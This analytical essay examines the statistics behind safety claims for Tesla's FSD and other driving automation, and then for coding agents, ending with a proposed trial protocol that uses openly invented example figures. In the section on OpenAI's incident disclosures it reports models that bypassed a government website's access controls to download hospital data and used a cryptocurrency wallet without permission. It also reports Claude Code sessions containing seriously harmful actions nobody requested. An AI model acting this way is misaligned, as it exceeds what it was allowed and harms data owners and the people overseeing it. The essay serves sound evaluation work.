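In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". Reuters (2026) attributed most of the claimed difference to a mismatch in what counted as a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters with airbag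 crashes on both sides, and the multiple fell from 10 to about 3. Two other researchers checked the calculation.

Benedetti warned that even the figure of 3 doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver. That figure still compared new Teslas with much older cars, and it included Autopilot, which people used mostly on highways.

Tesla's account of its method suggests another mismatch in the same direction. Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles involved in tow-away crashes. If one car is towed and the other drives away with a dented bumper, both seem to count towards the national rate, whereas a Tesla counts only if its own restraints deploy.

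Tesla replies that it chose the closest of three federal sources. Of the other two, one consists mostly of minor crashes and the other covers only fatal ones. But according to Reuters, the source Tesla chose also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared crashes with the same outcome. Tesla also points to an error that biases the comparison against it, since American police never hear about an estimated 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Police probably hear about most crashes that require a tow truck, so this underreporting is unlikely to make up for a factor of three.

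Tesla's November 2025 report improved on its earlier ones by leaving out Autopilot and separating highways from other roads. The headline claim fell to about seven times fewer major collisions, but the US average used for comparison was still based on tow-away crashes. In the report, manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 2.3 million miles between major collisions, and the average US vehicle went 699,000. If the mismatch again inflates the difference about threefold, the average vehicle would go about 2.1 million miles between comparable collisions, almost as far as the Teslas. Much of the gap that newer cars seemed to explain may therefore come from counting milder crashes in the US average. This check is rough, partly because Tesla also counts collisions that set off restraints other than airbags.

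### Benchmarks built from Tesla's own cars

The separate figures for highways look like additional evidence. But Tesla derives the national highway rate from its own cars, as described earlier:

US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate / manual Tesla overall rate).

Dividing both sides by the manual Tesla highway rate shows that the average vehicle must come out worse than a manually driven Tesla by the same factor on highways as overall. In Tesla's figures, the factor is 3.3 in both cases. The highway benchmark therefore contains no information about how often other cars crash on highways.

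Tesla estimates the national rate of minor collisions by multiplying the national rate of major ones by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own cars. The tow-away mismatch therefore also affects the report's claim of seven times fewer minor collisions, so that claim doesn't independently confirm the one about major collisions.

Koopman also objects that the report misses some crashes. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. These omissions make Teslas look safer relative to the average vehicle, whose crashes reach federal databases through the police. They would bias the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if they were more common in one group than in the other, which nobody outside Tesla can check. Tesla also publishes no death rate, because a car's sensors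 don't record whether anyone died, but Koopman points out that the company has to report known deaths to NHTSA anyway.

Koopman also suspects that Tesla left dangerous rural highways out of its highway category, but this objection is weaker. Tesla's benchmark has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, while NHTSA reports that death rates are 1.9 times as high on rural roads as on urban ones. Koopman treats these figures as contradictory, but rural roads aren't the same as highways, and deaths needn't follow the same pattern as collisions. Tesla's definition of a highway is vague, as Koopman says, but these figures don't show that the definition is wrong.

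Koopman concludes that the report provides "nothing useful" about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison could find FSD either more or less dangerous. That conclusion was reasonable in November 2025, but Tesla has since released the miles and collisions by road class examined earlier, which make it more likely than not that FSD has some safety benefit.

In its latest report, from October 2026, Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead. If Tesla still uses the tow-away benchmark, comparing the same outcomes for both groups would give a figure closer to three.

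### Crash counts without mileage

Critics have made the opposite mistake by counting crashes without accounting for miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead's figures for January to September 2026 show 950 crashes with airbags deployed, up 171% from a year earlier. Such counts are useful for finding defects, but they also rise when more people use the system. FSD mileage in Tesla's North American data grew about 350% between 2024 and 2025. If it grew even half as fast the next year, that would account for the whole increase in crashes.

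The shift towards city driving explains part of the decline in miles per collision that Motorhead reports. At FSD's 2025 collision rates, an increase in the share of miles driven off the highway from 36% to 42% would by itself raise collisions per mile by about 7%.

The federal counts also can't directly replace Tesla's. Motorhead's figures imply about 145 crashes with airbag deployment off the highway from January to September 2025, for all Teslas using driver assistance. Tesla's dossier for European regulators lists 206 major collisions off the highway for the same months, even though it covers only newer cars using FSD. The dossier also counts crashes in Canada and crashes that deployed restraints other than airbags, and the two sources may classify roads differently, so dividing one source's crashes by the other's miles would give a meaningless rate.

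### The first European results

After the Dutch approval, Tesla posted results for 10 April to 5 June 2026. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026) gives the figures from that post:

| Netherlands | FSD distance (million km) | FSD collisions | Manual distance (million km) | Manual collisions | Expected collisions on FSD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
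| Highway | 16.6 | 0 | 158.7 | 33 | 3.5 |
| Other roads | 7.0 | 3 | 152.9 | 109 | 5.0 |
| All | 23.6 | 3 | 311.6 | 142 | 8.4 |

Tesla reported 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD. But 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance. Applying the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads gives 8.4 expected collisions. FSD had three, so the standardised rate ratio is 3 / 8.4, or 0.36, which means 2.8 times fewer collisions. With only three collisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.04, which includes both a reduction of more than 90% and no effect.

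The record of no highway collisions is less impressive than it sounds, because only 3.5 would be expected at the manual rate. If FSD had no effect, there would still be about a 3% chance of seeing none.

Tesla updated the figures twice as more countries approved the system. The July figures are in *Europe* (Alvarez, 2026), and those to 24 August are in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026).

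| Period from 10 April 2026 | FSD collisions | Tesla's headline | Expected collisions | Standardised rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 June, Netherlands | 3 | 3.5 times fewer | 8.4 | 0.36 (0.07–1.04) |
| To 26 July, five countries | 6 | 5.2 times fewer | 25.6 | 0.23 (0.09–0.51) |
| To 24 August, five countries | 12 | 4.1 times fewer | 40.5 | 0.30 (0.15–0.52) |

The headline figure rose from 3.5 to 5.2 and then fell to 4.1, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that these changes mean little. FSD drivers had six collisions in the four weeks after the July update, as many as in the previous fifteen weeks. They were driving farther each week by then, and chance could easily explain the rest of the increase.

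By late August, chance could no longer explain the whole difference between FSD and manual driving, but selective use still might. The data divide roads into only two categories, which is even cruder than the four in the North American data. If the true ratio were 0.52, at the upper end of the interval, hidden differences would need to make manual driving only about twice as dangerous to explain it. At 0.30, they would need to make it more than three times as dangerous.

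The posts also leave out how severe the collisions were. The counts must include minor collisions, because the manual-driving rate per highway mile is about three times the European rate of major collisions in Tesla's dossier. It is unclear whether the manual distance includes the weeks before each country approved FSD (10 June in Belgium, for example). If it does, differences between countries and seasons could affect the ratio.

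All these drivers were also new to the system, and the Volvo trial suggests that they may become less attentive over time. The European result is compatible with the 0.47 for minor collisions in North America, and there isn't yet good reason to think that FSD works better in Europe.

### Emergency braking and other near misses

Collisions are rare, so Tesla also publishes near-miss measures. In the five European countries, it reports 13.8 times fewer automatic emergency braking events with FSD than in manual driving, 9.4 times fewer harsh accelerations, 8.0 times fewer episodes of harsh braking and 7.6 times fewer hard swerves. These measures give precise results within weeks, but they may not predict collisions.

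Tesla argues that emergency braking activates only when a crash is imminent, so fewer activations mean fewer dangerous situations. It cites studies in which cars fitted with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes. Those studies show that emergency braking prevents crashes, but they don't show that a driver or system with fewer activations is safer.

The dossier has the data to test this because it lists emergency braking and major collisions for the same cars, roads and months. The two middle columns compare FSD with manual driving, and the last two show the number of braking events per major collision.

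| Road class | Rate ratio, emergency braking | Rate ratio, major collisions | Braking events per collision, FSD | Braking events per collision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.27 | 0.55 | 263 | 557 |
| Arterial | 0.20 | 0.31 | 239 | 383 |
| Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.50 | 115 | 304 |
| Local access | 0.16 | 0.60 | 94 | 344 |

On every class of road, emergency braking suggests a much larger benefit than collisions do. Local roads have the largest reduction in emergency braking (84%) but the smallest in major collisions (40%). The last two columns show far fewer braking events per collision with FSD, whereas the ratios would be similar if braking events were a good substitute for collisions.

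One likely reason is that FSD and emergency braking detect many of the same hazards. When FSD detects a stopped car, it slows down early, so the emergency brakes don't activate. But both systems may miss the car, resulting in a collision without an emergency braking event. The measure would then reflect the situations FSD handles well and omit its most dangerous errors. Drivers may also take over before the emergency brakes activate.

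Harsh acceleration is an even weaker substitute. On North American highways, cars accelerated hard about 19 times per 1,000 miles when driven manually and once with FSD. People who own fast electric cars often accelerate hard because they enjoy it or are in a hurry. Software that doesn't do this is more comfortable to ride in and may be somewhat safer, but a 94% reduction in harsh acceleration is almost no help in estimating how many crashes it prevents.

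Tesla's trained European testers, who take over from FSD as little as possible, had 37 emergency braking events in 54,000 miles on local roads. That is about the same rate as European customers driving manually, whereas North American customers had 84% fewer events with FSD than without it. Tesla attributes the difference to the small sample and a mix of software versions. It could also arise because ordinary drivers take over on difficult streets and the testers don't, but the sample is too small to tell.

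### What European regulators checked

The 2026 dispute over these statistics was partly about which ones regulators had relied on. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted in May called Tesla's safety report misleading marketing. Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labelled driving videos. They described FSD hitting a concrete wall and nearly hitting children. Their accounts are evidence that such failures happen but can't show how often, because Tesla assigned them the clips. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

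In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent a link to its safety report to the Dutch authority, RDW, in 2024. Tesla had also sent Swedish regulators slides in which it claimed seven times fewer crashes and said that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, most of the roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads each year. That estimate assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each replacement is at least seven times safer.

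RDW says it doesn't rely on marketing claims or external statistics. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (2026), its staff spent over 3,000 hours on more than 1,000 test runs, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and reviewed the statistical analysis. They compared European test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, which is a far better comparison than the one in Tesla's slides.

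But the test cars had covered only 1.8 million kilometres. Manually driven Dutch Teslas average fewer than one collision over that distance, so it was too short for RDW to learn whether FSD reduces collisions. Its conclusion must rest on how the system behaved in tests, on near misses, or on data from elsewhere. Such tests can show that a system meets the rules, which is the purpose of a type approval.

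RDW also wrote in June that cars using FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". Tesla had just reported three collisions in almost the same distance. RDW may have judged that FSD didn't cause them, but it doesn't define "relevant", and the phrase could easily make readers think there had been no collisions.

*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council, asked RDW to publish its evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such as emergency braking already achieve. It also asked how RDW had assessed drivers' overreliance after weeks or months of use. RDW has since explained that Tesla must report data monthly rather than yearly. RDW also says that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance. That doesn't answer the council's first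 question, because other driver assistance may be no safer than manual driving with emergency braking. RDW says it can't publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

On 1 September, Tesla released the dossier itself. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* (2026) reports that Tesla had shared it with regulators in EU countries in April. The dossier uses the right comparator and gives counts and miles, so it gave regulators, and later the public, much better evidence than the slides did. Tesla's strongest defence is that FSD also does well against Tesla's own manually driven cars, so its case doesn't depend on the US average. That comparison is free of the tow-away error, but it is still affected by drivers choosing when to use FSD.

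EU governments remain divided over approving Tesla's driver-assistance software. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports approval, while Alvarez reports that France rejected the system in July. The meeting to consider approval will now take place on 15 December, according to *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the system now goes by that name and that the European Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

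In the United States, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June to examine Tesla's claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) repeats the objections about tow-away crashes, older cars, the five-second rule and lost data. The senators also complain that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts details from its federal crash reports. They want NHTSA to also collect miles, road types, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. That would let outsiders repeat calculations like the ones here without waiting for a company to volunteer the numbers.

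### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has a simpler problem because its robotaxis have no driver who can switch the system off before a difficult junction. Its statistics therefore cover every mile of a trip. Waymo decides which cities and streets its cars serve, but outsiders can see where they drive and compare them with human drivers in the same places.

Reuters reports that Waymo adjusts its comparison with human drivers for the types of road and neighbourhood its cars use. Waymo counts the same outcome for its own cars and for human drivers, such as crashes in which an airbag deploys, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Koopman cites a figure from late 2025 of 79% fewer airbag crashes, a reduction by a factor of 4.8, and considers Waymo's benchmark much more careful than Tesla's.

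Some of the objections to Tesla's figures could still apply to Waymo's. A benchmark of all cars in a city includes many older ones without emergency braking, so part of the difference may come from Waymo's cars being newer. If Waymo pauses its service in storms while people keep driving, matching by place and road won't correct for the weather. Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which lowers their injury rate. These problems are probably smaller than those in Tesla's comparison with the US average, because most of the bias there comes from drivers choosing when to use the system, and Waymo's cars have no driver to make that choice.

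Crash rates also miss other kinds of harm. In their letter, the senators cite a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, and they ask NHTSA to collect data on such incidents. They also cite a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers". One reason for doubt is that NHTSA doesn't require anyone to verify companies' statistics.

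Tesla now has driverless cars too, and their crash record would avoid the selection problem because no driver chooses when to use the software. But it is too early for a comparison. Motorhead estimates that these cars had driven nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, a distance in which manually driven Teslas would have about 1.5 major collisions on urban collector roads. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes, but federal reporting rules also cover crashes much milder than major collisions. In some of the 24, a person was driving remotely but Tesla reported that its software was engaged, which may make the software look worse than it is.

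### General Motors and blame

General Motors has claimed that drivers had no at-fault crashes in 700 million miles with Super Cruise. Koopman, who relays the claim, notes that this doesn't mean they had no crashes. If Super Cruise drivers had major collisions as often as people driving Teslas manually on highways, they would have had about 150 in that distance. At FSD's highway rate, they would have had about 80. The count of zero therefore probably depends on how fault was assigned.

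Blame is especially hard to assign for partial automation, because the driver is responsible for supervising it. If the system misses a stopped truck and the driver fails to brake, the company can call the crash the driver's fault. By that standard, almost any supervised system could have no at-fault crashes. Counting only at-fault crashes also leaves out collisions that the system causes by braking for no reason.

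Tesla's customer figures are better in this respect because they include collisions regardless of fault, and Koopman credits the company for this. For its European test fleet, however, the dossier lists no collisions "due to" FSD's performance in 793,000 miles but doesn't give the number of collisions from all causes.

### What a safety statistic should include

The RAVE checklist mentioned earlier covers where and in what conditions a system drives. Supervised systems also need information about when people use them. A company that claims its system reduces crashes should publish:

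- the number of crashes and miles in each group, by road class and driving conditions, with a confidence interval for the rate ratio
- one definition of a crash for both groups, regardless of fault, and an estimate of how many crashes the data miss
- results for the same models and hardware driven manually, preferably by the same owners
- how much people drove with the system off when they could have used it
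- results for several time windows after a handover, with the miles reassigned along with the crashes
- at least one negative control that the company chose before seeing the results
- the old figures beside the new ones whenever a definition changes

Tesla's dossier largely meets the first requirement for road class but not for driving conditions, and only part of the third. None of the other items would require Tesla to reveal where anyone drove. If the company considers the detailed records too sensitive to publish, it could give them to a university for an independent check, as Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council suggested to Reuters.

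## Language-model assistants and agents

Companies that sell chatbots and coding agents would find it harder than carmakers to publish such statistics. People give these systems one task at a time, and tasks have no common unit like a mile. The harm can take months to appear, and the company's logs rarely include the tasks people did without the system.

### Tasks have no standard size

Programmers save edits to shared code as commits and often group commits into pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the project. Either could serve as the unit of exposure, but some agents' work is visible mainly as commits and others' mainly as pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares its own count of commits with another team's count of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits, while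 Anthropic's Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. A harm rate per pull request would therefore cover most of Codex's visible work and very little of Claude Code's.

Pull requests also vary greatly in size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. A pattern that can indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's. But the median number of later commits to the main file per 100 changed lines was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Claude Code therefore looks about twice as risky per pull request but about ten times as easy to maintain per line. The size of its pull requests could explain much of both differences.

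### Harm that nobody has noticed

Unlike most crashes, a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never tell the company what happened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a model to find failures from users' responses. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but only if users notice them during the conversation. An assistant with more persuasive wrong answers would therefore appear safer. The second trial in Nairobi avoided this problem by contacting patients whether or not anyone had complained.

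The comparison group is often missing too. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but such records can't show how often the same people caused harm when they worked without it. Public code doesn't provide a comparison group either, because programmers don't have to disclose AI use. When Khosravani and Mockus searched only for Claude Code's own account, they found 3.3% of the commits they identified by combining several methods.

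Many changes labeled human may therefore involve AI. Suppose an agent halves the share of changes that cause harm, from 4% to 2%, but programmers also used it for half of the changes that the analyst labels human. The rate in the "human" group is then 3%, and the agent's estimated rate ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.50. If the agent increased harm, the same mislabeling would make the increase look smaller.

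### Which tasks people delegate

People decide both which tasks to give an agent and how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they do so especially during complex tasks. If people watch the agent most closely when they expect trouble, closely supervised sessions will include more of the dangerous work, and supervision may look harmful.

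The mix of work recorded for a single agent can depend on the type of record. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of the classifiable pull requests from an agent called Devin, but only 21% of its classifiable commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of those commits. An analyst who used only one type of record would get a harm rate for an unrepresentative part of Devin's work.

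### When developers won't work without AI

Strong preferences for AI can distort the results of even a randomised experiment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two experiments in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The experiments measured speed, but a study of harm could have the same problems.

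In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these results unreliable, because more developers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

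METR thinks the missing tasks were mostly ones where AI saves a lot of time, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. Some of this selection already happened in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment for tasks that felt especially important or daunting. Losing such tasks would be a bigger problem for a study of harm, because mistakes in important work can do the most damage.

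Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, if they finish them. But some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose the groups with and without AI each have 800 easy tasks, 5% of which cause harm, and 200 hard tasks, 30% of which do. If AI has no effect and developers finish everything, each group has 100 harmful tasks out of 1,000. If developers without AI abandon half of their hard tasks, their group has 70 harmful tasks out of 900, so AI appears to increase the harm rate by 29%.

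METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, but then even more of them might refuse to take part.

### OpenAI's 19 incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October. In one case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it didn't have permission to use. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

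Like crash counts without mileage, these reports can't show whether using agents increases harm. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the agents attempted, and nobody has measured how often people given the same work do something similar. Some of the 19 incidents happened during OpenAI's own testing, so dividing the total by the number of tasks customers delegated would give a meaningless rate.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how closely a company monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations, which could increase the number it reports even if its agents behave better. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed incidents much more severe than those it lists.

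### Manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each action, and they approved 97% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier checks actions instead and blocks those that seem dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

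The ratio is 0.38, but users chose the mode, and Anthropic does not report adjusting for the type of work. A programmer might approve every step when working on a live database but use auto mode for a prototype that nobody depends on.

The denominator is also a problem because it includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags all 63 in each mode, plus enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would appear to prevent 62% of serious harm even though both modes had the same amount. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode.

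Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this selection by testing people and the classifier on the same commands. It showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and 13.6% of them refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects.

The change of default offers a way to study real use. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. An analyst could compare the change in serious harm per session on individual and team plans with the change on enterprise plans, counting sessions in every mode, as in the proposed study of the Dutch approval. But Anthropic planned to extend the default to enterprise customers within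 about a month, so the comparison may cover only a short period.

### How often people undo an agent's work

For code, researchers have at least compared one possible sign of harm, the revert rate, with and without agents. When a change causes problems, programmers often revert it, restoring the earlier code. Kraishan studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people in public projects, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The last column below multiplies the revert rate by the share of pull requests that projects merged.

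| Author | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging | Reverts per 100 pull requests opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 8.8 |
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.0 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 7.8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 6.2 |

Among merged pull requests, only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Devin looks worse than people per merged pull request but slightly better per opened pull request, because projects merged only about half of those it opened. As with partial automation, these rates measure the agent and its human supervisors together.

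Kraishan points out that nobody assigned the tasks at random, and that people may give agents small, clearly specified tasks. The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different projects. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents had also worked, but those projects contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of these came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If maintainers there revert changes less readily, Codex will look safer than it is.

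Revert rates also depend on how a revert is defined. Kraishan's method appears to count a pull request as reverted if any revert touches its most-changed file, so changes to busy files may be counted when someone undid different work. Khosravani and Mockus, who counted commits, found much lower rates. Programmers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For the agent OpenHands, the rates were 1.4% for its commits and 1.0% for human ones. These comparisons are crude, partly because bug fixes made up 55% of Claude Code's commits and 42% of people's.

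### Fewer reverts per change, more reverts in total

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare developers who started using AI with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not increase. The paper estimates that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, which means that the share fell by about 22% even though the number of reverts rose.

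Even the fall in the rate may not mean that the code improved. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so problems may have gone unnoticed for longer. The study also attributes each revert to the developer who wrote it, not to the one whose change it undid. If a developer who doesn't use AI reverts a change made by one who does, the revert counts against the developer who doesn't. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

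They found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This does not show that colleagues undid fewer of the AI-written pull requests.

Studies of whole projects have found less favourable results. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared open-source projects before and after they adopted agents, using similar projects as controls. Automated warnings about possible faults rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 39%. But the projects that adopted agents already differed from the controls in some months before adoption, so agents may not have caused the whole increase. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes an earlier study of Cursor that found increases of 30% and 41% in the same two measures.

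These findings can be consistent with the low revert rates, because a revert shows that someone noticed a problem, while complex code may cause problems years later or never. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial of whether AI-assisted code is harder for other programmers to maintain, and He and colleagues report that it found no such effect. Most of the revert data come from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. There is no good evidence yet on whether today's coding agents increase or reduce harm compared with people doing the same tasks.

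### A protocol for a coding agent

Randomising AI tools inside a software company is feasible. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta ran randomised "safety trials" of AI-generated fixes. The first trial found a problem with review times, so Meta changed how engineers saw the fixes and ran a second, which found none. Meta measured safety by how long reviews took, but a similar trial could count reverts and serious faults.

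The protocol below follows the structure used earlier for driving. Tickets are written requests for software changes. The comparator is a programmer who writes the code with AI suggestions, because METR's experience suggests that many programmers would refuse to work without any AI.

| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every ticket that a programmer takes on, if both methods are available and nobody has attempted it before. Programmers can't hold tickets back. |
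| Difficulty | Before the programmer chooses a method, a separate model scores the ticket from its text and the existing code. The programmer doesn't see the score. |
| Strategies | "Agent": the agent writes the change and the programmer reviews it. "Suggestions": the programmer writes the change with AI suggestions. |
| Assignment | The programmer records a choice when taking the ticket. For a random third of the tickets they want to give the agent, a lottery then decides between the two methods. |
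| Time zero and follow-up | From the assignment of the ticket and method until 90 days after the team merges the change or closes the ticket without one. |
| Outcome | A revert of the change, or an incident such as an outage or lost data that engineers trace to work on the ticket without knowing which method the programmer used. |
| Negative control | Incidents during the 90 days before time zero, in the files that the ticket is likely to affect. |
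| Causal contrast | The share of tickets that lead to harm with "agent", divided by the share with "suggestions", for tickets that programmers want to give the agent. |
| Analysis | Keep each ticket in its assigned group, even if the programmer switches method or gives up. Standardise the tickets outside the lottery by difficulty. Allow for repeated tickets from the same programmer and project. |

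Counting starts with the ticket because an agent can delete data before anyone merges its work. It continues for 90 days after merging so that agents' and programmers' changes are in use for the same length of time. If follow-up ended 90 days after the ticket, a change that an agent finished in 2 days would be in use for 88 days, while one that took a programmer 20 days would be in use for 70. Faults in the agent's change would then have more time to appear.

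The difficulty score plays the same role as the software's tags in the German mammography study. It should exclude past incidents so that they can serve as the negative control. Neither method can have affected incidents from before the ticket, but code that often breaks is probably also risky to change.

Security flaws can stay hidden for more than 90 days, so the company should also audit a random sample of changes from each group. If 1% of changes contained a serious flaw, the company would need about 5,000 audits per group to detect a halving of that rate. AI reviewers could make this affordable, but the company would have to check that they find flaws equally well in both kinds of code.

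### Invented results for 100,000 tickets

Suppose programmers want to give the agent 60,000 of 100,000 tickets. The lottery covers 20,000 of these, and the agent gets the other 40,000. Programmers do the remaining 40,000 tickets with suggestions, as they prefer. These are the results outside the lottery:

| Difficulty | Agent tickets | Harmful | Suggestion tickets | Harmful | Expected harmful agent tickets |
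|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24,000 | 384 | 8,000 | 160 | 480 |
| Medium | 12,000 | 480 | 16,000 | 800 | 600 |
| High | 4,000 | 432 | 16,000 | 1,920 | 480 |
| All | 40,000 | 1,296 | 40,000 | 2,880 | 1,560 |

The crude ratio is 0.45, but standardising by difficulty raises it to 1,296 / 1,560, or 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.90). The agent still seems to prevent about a sixth of the harm.

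The negative control suggests that this benefit isn't real. Suppose 1,200 of the agent's tickets concerned files with a recent incident, compared with the 1,500 expected from other tickets of the same difficulty. That ratio is 0.80, so programmers gave the agent safer work in ways the difficulty score didn't capture. If this selection changed the main outcome by the same factor, the corrected ratio would be 0.83 / 0.80, or 1.04.

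In the lottery, 324 of the 10,000 tickets assigned to the agent led to harm, compared with 310 of the 10,000 assigned to suggestions. The ratio is 1.05, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.22. The interval includes no effect and a modest benefit or harm, but excludes the 17% reduction estimated by standardisation. The lottery and the corrected estimate agree because the numbers in this example were chosen to make them agree. With real data, the lottery would test whether the difficulty score and the negative control are good enough to use where randomising isn't possible.

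The company that He and colleagues studied produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months, so a business of that size could collect 100,000 tickets in a little over a year. Such a trial is much easier than one of driving automation because reverts are far more common than serious crashes. But if only 1 ticket in 10,000 led to lost data, a trial would need about 500,000 tickets in each group to detect a halving of that rate, so several companies would have to pool their results.

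The lottery also doesn't measure harm from the extra work that agents make possible. The company could measure it by giving teams access to the agent on randomly chosen dates and counting all incidents, whichever method caused them.
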